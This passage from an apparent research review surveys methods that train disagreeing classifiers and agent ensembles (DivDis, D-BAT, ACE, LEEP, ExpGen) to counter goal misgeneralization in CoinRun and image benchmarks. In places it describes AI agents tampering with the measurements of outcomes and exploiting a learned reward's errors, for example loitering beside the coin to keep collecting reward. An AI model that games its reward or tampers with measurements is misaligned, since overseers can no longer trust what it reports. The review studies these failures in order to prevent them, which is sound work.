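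The easiest way for heads to disagree may also have nothing to do with the goal. If the new levels have a background that never appeared in training, a head could learn to detect the wall on the old backgrounds and give the opposite answer on the new one. This head would fit every label and contradict a wall detector on every new frame. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails in this way when telling new data from old is easier than learning a different feature. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE, whose heads may use unrelated features to disagree. Unlabeled frames should therefore differ from the training frames mainly in how the candidate concepts combine. That is easy to arrange in CoinRun by moving only the coin, but it is much harder when one doesn't know what the proxy might be.

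### Choosing among the hypotheses

Once the heads have learned different concepts, choosing between them requires information from outside the training data. A few labels can be enough if the examples are well chosen. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabeled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that matches the most labels. Among the eight frames above, A would come first, with a difference of 0.7. Labeling it "rewarded" would favor head 1. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but in one experiment a single label identified the better of two heads.

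People can label randomly chosen examples before training begins, but many of those labels are wasted because the heads agree on the examples. With a mix rate of 0.1, there is an 18.5% chance that 16 random labels will include no example on which the concepts differ.

A person can also choose a head without labeling any new examples, by using heat maps that show which part of an image each head relies on. On the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, the two DivDis heads gave the same answer for a training image, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the second head from that one image.

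Armstrong and colleagues reduced the decision to one choice between two images. Each image represents what one reward hypothesis scores highly, and a human overseer picks the one that shows success. This single bit of information selected the coin hypothesis for their CoinRun agent.

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with the measurements that are supposed to show whether an outcome is good. In their data, the agent never tampered when the outcome was good. The only possible disagreement was therefore a good measurement with a bad outcome, so they trained on that group alone. The structure of the task thus determined from the start which head was meant to track the real outcome.

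If nobody is available to choose, an agent can hedge. Armstrong and colleagues' "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two reward hypotheses, so it has a reason to pursue both the coin and the wall. Averaging is only mildly cautious, because the agent prefers a plan that scores 1 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other (an average of 0.5) to a plan that scores 0.4 on both. An agent that maximized its worst score would choose the second plan. Pagliardini and colleagues instead average the classifiers' predictions, which gives an uncertain answer wherever the classifiers disagree. The average for frame A is 0.55, and a system could ask for help in response to such a value.

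None of these procedures can recover a concept that no head has learned. They also need correct information about the examples where the concepts differ, either from a person or from a fact about the task. This is easy to get when the concepts are a coin and a wall, but an engineer who misses subtle bugs in code would select the wrong head.

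## How well disagreeing classifiers recover the intended concept

Researchers have tested disagreement training mostly on images and short texts. These tasks have no agent, so a good result shows that a classifier has learned the intended concept, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on the classifier's outputs would pursue it. The tasks are still useful because researchers can make two concepts coincide in every training example and then check whether the classifiers separate them.

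### Birds, faces and chest X-rays

Most of these studies use Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues kept only the training pictures in which the bird matches its background, so a classifier could get every label right using either the bird or the background. They trained a two-headed DivDis network with unlabeled pictures of all four combinations, then used 16 labels to choose the better head. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination it gets wrong most often. A classifier that uses only the background scores about zero because it is wrong on every mismatched picture.

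Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with a plain ensemble of two models, and 82.4% with DivDis. Using labels to choose the better member of the plain ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Most of DivDis's gain therefore came from training its heads to differ rather than from the extra labels.

DivDis also improved accuracy on faces and text. In one set of celebrity photographs, lipstick perfectly predicted in the training data whether a person's mouth was open, and DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.0% to 85.6%. In a set of sentence pairs, negation words indicated which pairs were contradictions, and DivDis raised accuracy from 22.8% to 71.5%.

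The gain was much smaller for a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. For sick patients without a drain, this figure was 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.737 with DivDis.

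D-BAT shows a similar pattern. Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on colored digits in which the color identified the digit, then tested them on digits in random colors. Accuracy was 12.3% with ordinary training and 90.2% with D-BAT. On Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday items in several visual styles, ordinary training scored 50.4% and D-BAT 51.1%, a difference within the noise. But D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% on one realistic task, detecting tumors in tissue images from a new hospital.

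These scores depend on having suitable unlabeled data. When the unlabeled tissue images came from a different hospital than the test images, D-BAT's accuracy fell to 88.8%. On stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, where guessing would score 50%, it fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabeled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

### Six datasets at five mix rates

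Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, and D-BAT on six datasets in which two concepts always coincide in training. Three are simple: points on a plane, digits stacked with clothes, and digits stacked with vehicles. The others are versions of Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs (with hair color as the intended concept and gender as the other), and the sentence pairs. They set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, and 1, and trained each method from three random seeds. They ran ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 and again with 0.5.

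Daniels and colleagues scored each pair of heads on both concepts, so a method had to recover both the intended concept and the shortcut to score well. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat every other method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as their loss functions would suggest, and both got worse further from those values. D-BAT's median score was low at every mix rate. They think this is because some of the datasets have no clearly simpler concept for D-BAT's first classifier to learn.

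The team used true test labels to decide which head to score on which concept, but not to tune the methods. With two heads, this choice supplies only one bit of information and doesn't affect training, though a real user would need a source for that bit.

ACE also benefited from knowledge that a user might lack. In the celebrity photographs, one kind of disagreement makes up about 49% of the unlabeled pictures and the opposite kind about 1%, but dividing a bound of 0.5 equally would require ACE to find 25% of each. The team therefore used the pooled version of ACE for the three realistic datasets and the equal division for the simple ones. In a further test, this choice mattered a lot, and each version did better on the kind of data the team had chosen it for.

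### Waterbirds with a few exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds training set, in which about 5% of the pictures show a bird on the wrong background. They again used test labels, presumably to match the heads to the concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations for the worst group.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
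|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

On the worst group, ACE with a bound of 0.5 is only 3.2 points ahead of DivDis, well within the variation between runs. ACE has a much clearer advantage in recognizing the background. This advantage matters if a person has to choose between the heads, because the choice is easier when each head has learned one recognizable concept.

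With a bound of 0.1, ACE did hardly better on the worst group than ordinary training. This bound is correct but very loose, because the concepts disagree on about half of the unlabeled Waterbirds pictures. A cautious bound can therefore remove most of the benefit.

D-BAT's low accuracy on Waterbirds, 60.2%, may partly reflect the weight that Daniels and colleagues gave its disagreement loss. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on the same dataset. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15, although they note that D-BAT's developers had found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. Too large a weight could make D-BAT reverse correct answers.

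Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets for detecting measurement tampering, where the task is to distinguish genuinely good outcomes from fake ones. ACE did better than DivDis on both and came within one percentage point of the best method on one, although that method could also use the pattern of agreement among several measurements.

### The unlabeled data and the network

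The teams that developed these methods ran all the comparisons above. Benoit and colleagues, who developed none of the three, tested DivDis and D-BAT using the published code. They assumed that someone would always choose the best classifier, so a low score means no classifier learned the intended concept.

On the stacked digits and vehicles, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from the value that suits each method. Choosing the best weight for the disagreement loss at each mix rate did not solve the problem. The effect was much weaker on the celebrity photographs. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but each was smaller than two percentage points.

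The results also depended on the choice of network. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. The best choice beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no single network was best on both datasets. With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4% on Waterbirds. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, did not predict its performance on these datasets. The network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis on both.

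In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the right network depends on the unlabeled data. They divided the ten categories of a photograph collection into two sets of five, and the task was to tell which set a picture belonged to. They had two wrong rules, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet18, a common image network, tends to learn. For training, they kept only pictures on which both wrong rules give the right answer. They then trained D-BAT with each network on two different collections of unlabeled pictures:

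| Unlabeled pictures | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the fully connected network's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict the ResNet18's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training pictures were the same in all four cases. In each collection, the other wrong rule was right half the time. Because D-BAT assumes a mix rate of 1, it finds the intended rule only if its first classifier is wrong on all the unlabeled pictures.

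The mix rate therefore depends on which proxy the network learns as well as on the data. In CoinRun, for example, "at the wall" would differ from "at the coin" on a different number of frames than "moving right" would. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's lower bound is hard to choose, and this makes it harder, because the user may not know which proxy the bound refers to.

The other limit that Daniels and colleagues acknowledge is that heads can disagree over irrelevant features. Benoit and colleagues' results suggest that whether this happens also depends heavily on the choice of network. It is unknown whether ACE is equally sensitive to that choice, because its main comparison used one type of network for images and one for text. Benoit and colleagues recommend giving each classifier a different architecture and pretraining, so that the result depends less on any one network.

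### Beyond two heads

Two heads are enough if there are only two plausible concepts. Real tasks may have many, and disagreement training can in principle use any number of heads. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on points in a plane, and together the heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries consistent with the labels.

Images were harder in another of the team's tests, where each example combined four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label in training. They then scored the best head for each picture. Guessing would score 50%.

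| Picture | DivDis, two heads | DivDis, four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph of an object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every picture, but none of the heads learned much about the photograph, the hardest of the four pictures to classify. If the intended concept is much harder to learn than several others, adding a head for each concept may not be enough to find it.

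Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two classifiers. In their Waterbirds test, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four or five classifiers, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse as the number of classifiers grew toward 64. Training that many with D-BAT would have taken too much computation.

ACE is difficult to scale to more heads because $F$ heads have $2^F - 2$ disagreement groups. With a bound of 0.5 and batches of 64, each group gets 16 examples with two heads and one with five. Six heads have 62 groups, so each gets none after rounding down. The pooled version avoids this problem, but Daniels and colleagues trained only two heads in their benchmark experiments.

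Extra members are more useful when nobody has to choose among them. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to five D-BAT models, and these ensembles outperformed ordinary ones on Waterbirds and Office-Home. They also trained four-model ensembles on five categories of pictures and tested them on pictures from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar pictures, D-BAT was only slightly less accurate (91.2% against 92%). A system could use this uncertainty to detect a new situation, even if no member has learned the intended concept.

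The largest test so far comes from Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, who trained ensembles of 5 and 50 members on ImageNet. To save computing time, they compared only one random pair of members in each batch and trained only the last two layers of each network. Their method needs no separate unlabeled data. It makes the members disagree on training examples that the ensemble finds hard, giving example $n$ the weight

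$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that example and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss in the batch. An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree thus grows as the ensemble improves.

They tested the ensembles on several sets of unusual images. One was ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in other styles, such as comic-book drawings:

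| Method | Members | Best single member | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Plain ensemble | 5 | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| DivDis | 5 | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT | 5 | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| Disagreement on hard examples | 5 | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| Plain ensemble | 50 | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Disagreement on hard examples | 50 | 45.8% | 53.8% |

DivDis and D-BAT did worse than a plain ensemble, even though they used images from ImageNet-R as their unlabeled data. The new method did much better when it averaged its members' predictions, but it was less accurate on ordinary images, where its 50-member ensemble scored 83.6% against 85.5% for a plain one. Its best member was barely better than a single model, even when chosen using true labels. The improvement came from combining many different classifiers rather than from finding one that had learned a much better concept.

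If the proxy and the intended concept coincide on every training example, making classifiers disagree on the hard examples does not show where the two concepts differ. It also forces some of the classifiers to contradict correct labels.

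## From classifiers to an agent in CoinRun

A classifier that recognizes the coin can't play CoinRun, so in 2023 Armstrong and colleagues built a pipeline in which ACE learns two reward hypotheses and an agent then trains on them. The agent never receives a real reward in levels where the coin has moved.

### From unrewarded levels to a new policy

The pipeline starts with labeled frames from ordinary levels and up to 2,500 unlabeled frames from the first 50 steps of play in 50 new levels. ACE trains two reward hypotheses on both sets. Ideally, one responds to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level.

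Next, a person uses two images to pick one of the hypotheses, or a "prudent" agent takes the average of both. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in the new levels. At each step, it estimates the reward from the chosen hypothesis or the average and learns from that estimate as it would from a real reward. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents for 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many, so this last stage presumably redirects skills the agent already has instead of teaching it to play.

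The prudent agent differs from remedies that select training levels by regret mainly because it uses a learned reward. Those remedies need the true reward in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those levels and still look for safe behavior. The prudent agent was an early attempt at this.

### Four scores and two levels

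Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The simplest was a script that randomly alternated between running right and jumping right. The standard agent had trained only on ordinary levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted right-mover | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the human choice | 71.70% |

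The prudent agent beat the standard one by 6.29 percentage points, and the human choice added another 6.28. If these differences hold up in repeated training runs, about half of the total gain required no human information about the new levels. The best agent still failed in 28% of levels. Those levels were probably solvable, because Langosco and colleagues, who devised this test, put the coin only in places the agent can reach.

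In one short level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jump over the coin and continue right. The ACE agent then jumps back to get the coin, while the standard agent stays at the end, jumping up and down against the wall. An agent that was only heading right would have no reason to return for the coin, so turning back is better evidence of a changed goal than collecting the coin on the way would be.

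In another level, the coin is on an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight for the coin, while the standard agent stays stuck on the left. The standard agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, so its failure looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization. The ACE agent may have done better because it was pursuing the coin, or because it had trained on similar levels. Two selected levels also can't show how often either behavior occurs.

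### Exploration has to show the difference

The exploration stage provides the only evidence that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, so it must include frames in which the character is at one and not the other. This is fairly easy in CoinRun, because an agent that keeps running right will bump into many misplaced coins. Even the script got the coin in more than half of the levels. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Armstrong said he had seen good progress with half as many examples.

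Collecting useful frames could be much harder in other games. Suppose an agent that ignores the intended goal reaches it by accident in only 2% of levels. Then 50 levels of exploration have a 36% chance of including no such accident, and 25 levels have a 60% chance. The limit of 50 steps adds to the problem, because on a long level the agent may not reach the end wall, and then the frames that show the wall without the coin will be missing too.

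When exploration misses these frames, ACE still selects the frames on which its two heads differ most and trains the heads to differ more. The heads could then learn hypotheses that disagree about something irrelevant. Training more heads is unlikely to help, since Benoit and colleagues found that extra classifiers do not make up for unsuitable unlabeled data.

Even if the right frames are present, they may be rare. If the agent touches a misplaced coin for one frame in each of 25 of the 50 levels, those frames make up 1% of the 2,500. In batches of 64, which Daniels and colleagues later used for images, about 53% of batches would contain none of them. With a lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate, ACE would still pick three frames from every batch and train the heads to treat them as "coin but not wall". With a bound of 0.02, the number of frames rounds down to zero, and ACE doesn't train the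 heads to disagree. Larger batches would ease this problem. The CoinRun agent did learn to go for the coin, so Armstrong's team presumably found settings that worked.

### Two hypotheses, but which two?

ACE's contribution is to turn one set of labels into two candidate goals. The labels from ordinary levels fit "at the coin" and "at the wall", but they also fit "at both" and "at either one". The last two rules disagree whenever the character is at exactly one of the two places, and always in the same direction, because "at either one" gives a yes and "at both" gives a no.

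ACE's default loss would penalize this pair because it requires disagreements in both directions, but the variant that pools the disagreement groups would not. If the heads did settle on "both" and "either", a person choosing between them would have no right answer, because an agent rewarded for "both" would get no reward for a coin in the middle of a level, and an agent rewarded for "either" could go to the wall and ignore the coin. The prudent agent would be unaffected, because the average of "both" and "either" equals the average of "coin" and "wall" on every frame.

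A split on an unrelated feature would be worse, since neither version of the agent could recover from it. Daniels and colleagues expect this risk to grow when all the new data differ from the training data, for instance because every new case is harder. They suggest combining ACE with methods that make a network represent old and new data similarly. The CoinRun test avoids most of this risk because only the coin's position changes.

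The coin's small size may be another obstacle. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a misplaced coin is hard to detect in raw images because it covers so few pixels. A reward hypothesis built on a standard agent's internal features might be unable to represent the intended goal, whatever the loss function, because those features may not capture the coin at all. Armstrong's team gave its classifiers images of the game, which at least contain the coin.

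### One bit from a person, or none

Unrewarded play cannot show which hypothesis is correct. A person's choice between two images can, but this one bit of information is reliable only if the images distinguish the hypotheses. In ordinary levels, every rewarded frame shows the character at the coin and beside the wall, so both hypotheses may score that scene highest. A person shown two such images would have to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Images on which the hypotheses disagree most would be safer, such as a coin in the middle of a level for one and a bare wall for the other.

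Even good images can mislead, since a picture of the character touching a coin on a ledge fits both "at the coin" and "on a ledge". With only two options, the person also cannot say that both are wrong. Adding "neither" as a third answer would at least let them report that ACE had failed, and showing several images per hypothesis would make such a failure easier to notice.

The prudent agent avoids these problems but can have an incentive to leave the coin until last. Suppose each hypothesis gives its reward only once. An agent that takes the coin first then gets an average reward of at most 0.5, because the episode ends before it reaches the wall, while an agent that touches the wall and comes back for the coin can get nearly 1. Maximizing the average may therefore favor a longer and more dangerous route, which could be one reason why the prudent agent got the coin less often than the agent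 with the human choice.

### Training on an estimated reward

The final stage trains an agent to act on a hypothesis about the goal, using the classifier's reward estimates. This is a much harder test of the hypothesis than classification, because the agent learns to do whatever raises the estimated reward, including exploiting the classifier's errors. The 100,000 steps of play also produce 40 times as many frames as the exploration stage did, many of them in parts of the levels that exploration may never have reached.

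Small errors can add up when they recur at every step. Suppose the coin hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.01 to frames unrelated to the coin, and the agent uses these probabilities as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, wandering around for the full 1,000 steps gives a discounted return of about 6.3. Taking the coin after 50 steps ends the episode and gives about 1.4. The best policy would be to stay alive and avoid the coin, even though the classifier labels every frame correctly.

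Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 would remove this incentive but could create another. If a frame just short of the coin rounds up to 1, the agent can stand beside the coin and collect a reward at every step. Ending the episode at the first predicted reward would prevent that, but the agent could then finish next to the coin without taking it. These are cases of reward misspecification, an older problem that a learned reward can introduce while fixing goal misgeneralization.

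Both ACE agents got the coin more often than the standard agent, which suggests that no such exploit dominated in CoinRun. Short training may have helped, because it gave the agents little time to find errors. It is less clear what would happen with millions of steps, or with a goal harder to recognize than a coin.

### What Armstrong's team left out, and what came later

ACE was still proprietary in 2023, so outsiders could not reproduce the step that the whole result depends on. The paper covered one game and one proxy goal. It includes no ablation (a test that removes or alters one stage to measure its effect), so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from ACE and how much from extra practice in levels with misplaced coins. It also does not report how much scores varied across training runs. With 50,000 test levels, the choice of levels adds an error of only about 0.2 percentage points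 to each score, but another agent trained the same way might have scored quite differently.

Aligned AI, the Oxford company that developed ACE, called the result a breakthrough and said it was the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark. Kahn reported the claim with the caveat "if it holds up in real-world testing", but mistook the agent scripted to move right for one taking random actions.

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues, including the company's cofounders, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, published a loss function for ACE, along with the networks, learning rates and other settings used in their experiments. The paper still described the method as "patent pending". According to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, a University of Oxford profile, the company has turned ACE and other methods into patents and products.

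The 2025 paper also shows how much the results depend on choices that the CoinRun paper did not disclose. The best weight for the disagreement loss ranged from 1 to 8 across six datasets. Raising the lower bound gradually during training made a large difference when the bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low. The gradual increase may matter in CoinRun, where most frames show neither the coin nor the wall.

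Daniels and colleagues also compared two ways of deciding when to stop training the classifiers, neither of which needs labels from the new data. The total loss on held-out examples, both labeled and unlabeled, predicted ACE's accuracy on the new data almost perfectly. With the loss on the labeled examples alone, a better fit tended to go with lower accuracy. Similarly, in CoinRun, a developer who kept the hypotheses that best predicted the training rewards might discard the ones that had separated the coin from the wall.

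None of this fully explains the 2023 result. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as a class of algorithms and present one loss for it, but do not say whether the CoinRun agent used that loss. They mention goal misgeneralization as a motivation but do not cite the CoinRun study. In their experiments, no agent learns from the classifiers' outputs.

Neither the company nor anyone else appears to have run another agent experiment with ACE since the one in CoinRun. The loss is now published, so others can try independently. Anyone who does will have to choose a lower bound for the CoinRun frames, and the procedure Daniels and colleagues propose for this requires training the classifiers many times before the agent starts training on the new reward.

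## Ensembles of policies and agents that ask for help

A designer can train several complete agents, rather than several classifiers that label rewards, and combine the agents' actions or their estimates of future reward. This requires no frames from new levels because every agent learns from the ordinary training rewards. The system takes the action the agents agree on, and when they disagree, it can average their estimates, explore, or hand control to an expert.

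### Averaging agents to avoid lava

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues at Oxford, 2019) tested whether ensembles make agents safer on unseen levels. The team began with 5-by-5 grid worlds with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and either event ended the episode. The team counted entering the lava as a catastrophe but running out of time as an acceptable failure.

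The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return for each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate. Single agents walked into lava on unseen maps even after training on 1,000 others, so the team trained nine networks from different random initial weights and averaged their estimates. Suppose eight networks estimate the return for moving left into lava at −0.8 and the ninth mistakenly estimates it at 0.9. The ninth might step into the lava if it acted alone, but the average is −0.61, so the ensemble would choose another move.

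The team also trained a blocking classifier on the moves the agents had made in training, each labeled by whether it had led straight into lava. At test time, if the classifier assigns the agent's preferred move a high enough probability of catastrophe, the agent tries its next-best move. If every move is blocked, the episode ends.

Averaging and blocking both reduced catastrophes significantly, even with few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with a blocker solved fewer test maps than the plain agent, possibly because the classifier ruled out too many safe moves. Such a blocker also works only at the last moment, because it cannot recognize a move that makes a catastrophe several steps later unavoidable.

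That limitation matters in CoinRun, where the character cannot change course in midair and a badly timed jump can land it in lava about five steps later. Kenton's team removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. They combined the agents either by majority vote or by averaging the scores behind their action probabilities. Neither method led to significantly fewer catastrophes than a single agent. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suggests in a blog post that combining agents at every step can produce incoherent behavior over time. One agent may be preparing a long jump while another is preparing to stop, and a mixture of the two plans can be worse than either.

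The agents' disagreement was still useful as a warning. Each agent has a critic that estimates its future reward, so the team computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five estimates and combined them into a score:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each part counts, and a threshold on $U$ determines when to call a human. Including the standard deviation improved predictions of whether an agent would fall into lava on the next step when agents had trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predicting falls within ten steps, or when agents had trained on more levels. The longer window is the more relevant test because a one-step warning is of little use if the character is already falling.

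### LEEP and uncertainty about new levels

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why the best policy for the training levels can be a poor choice for new ones. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favors the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows works better in new zoos.

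They model this as a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. The map shows where the otters are, but the robot does not know how to read every map. In their "epistemic POMDP", each episode starts with a random draw of an environment $\mathcal{M}$ from all those that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and the agent does not know which one it is in. If the probabilities of the draw are right, a policy's return in this imagined problem equals its expected return at test:

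$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for this problem may need memory or randomness even when the best policy for each environment needs neither. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to name the item in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. An ordinary deep Q-network learned to give the same answer at every step, so when it was wrong on a new picture, it stayed wrong. Suppose that, given the agent's evidence, "shirt" has a probability of 0.8 and "coat" 0.2. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It says "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points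 on average, which is still far better than repeating one answer forever.

Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), approximates the range of possible environments by resampling the training levels. Each member trains on its own random selection, and the selections overlap. LEEP combines the members' policies by taking the highest probability that any member gives to an action and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

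$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}$$

Training penalizes each member for differing from this combined policy. Suppose three members give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while the fourth does the reverse. The combined policy gives each action 0.5, whereas a plain average would give "left" 0.7. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In this example it is about 0.37 for every member, and it would fall to zero if they all agreed.

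LEEP's penalty thus makes the members more similar, which is the opposite of what the disagreement training described earlier does to classifiers. Ghosh's team wants a single policy that works across all the selections of levels and acts more randomly where the members favor different actions. That randomness can help an agent get out of a dead end in an unfamiliar maze.

The team trained four-member ensembles on 200 levels of four Procgen games. On new levels, LEEP outperformed PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes eventually fell below its level before training, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty scored between PPO and LEEP on Maze, so part of LEEP's gain came from using the penalty to link the members.

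### ExpGen explores when the members disagree

Random actions search a maze inefficiently, so Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced them with a policy trained to explore. They had noticed that exploration carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking does. After training on 200 mazes, a reward-seeking agent scored 38.8% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while an exploring agent scored only 1.7% lower on its own objective. They attribute this to the route to a reward being easier to memorize than the varied behavior that exploration requires.

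Their method, ExpGen, starts by training the exploration policy. This policy ignores the game's reward and instead earns

$$r_I(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken version of the current screen and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar screen from earlier in the episode. The team used $k = 2$. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has seen in that episode, so the policy learns to keep moving to new places. In Maze it also learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching the cheese ends the episode and with it the chance of further exploration reward. The network has a memory, which it needs in order to keep track of where it has been.

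ExpGen then trains ten ordinary agents on the game's reward, without a penalty to link them. On a new level, it repeats the following procedure at every step:

1. Each of the ten agents proposes an action.
2. If enough of them propose the same action, ExpGen takes it.
3. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps, and then ExpGen consults the ten agents again.

The random number prevents a loop in which the exploration policy moves the character one square and the ten agents agree to move it back. Agreement requires six of the ten agents in Maze and eight in Heist.

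With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best method, and 56% for PPO. In Heist it solved 74% of new levels, against 45% for LEEP and 24% for PPO. The gain on Maze depended on the exploration policy. When Zisselman's team replaced that policy with random actions but kept the ensemble, the agent solved only 62% of new mazes.

In CoinRun, the team set the threshold to one. An action then needs support only from the agent that proposed it, so under the stated rule the exploration policy never has to take over. ExpGen scored 8.8 out of 10 and PPO scored 8.6, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

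Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring an unfamiliar level is dangerous when one wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest adding an ensemble whose members estimate how good each action is, so that the system avoids actions estimated to be unsafe.

### Agreement about skill and agreement about the goal

LEEP and ExpGen improve agents' skill on test levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels. Such tests measure skill, but they generally cannot distinguish an agent that learned the intended goal from one that learned a proxy. The Oxford study used the same kind of test, with the coin always on the right. None of the three teams tested agents on the altered levels in which Langosco and colleagues found that agents run past the coin.

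On those levels, agreement may mean only that every member has learned the same proxy. If ten CoinRun agents have all learned to go right, all ten will propose running past a misplaced coin, and ExpGen would take that action because they agree. Similarly, ten agents trained in mazes with the cheese always in the corner would agree on heading for the corner, even in a maze where reaching the cheese requires turning away from it. ExpGen's exploration policy would take over only when they could not agree on a route to the corner, and it would help them find one. ExpGen's better skills could therefore make it pursue the proxy more successfully.

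Adding more members does not solve this problem, because averaging can cancel errors that differ between members but not an error they all share. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does report that larger ensembles generalize better when a new policy learns to imitate them, for example in a reaching task with rotational symmetry.

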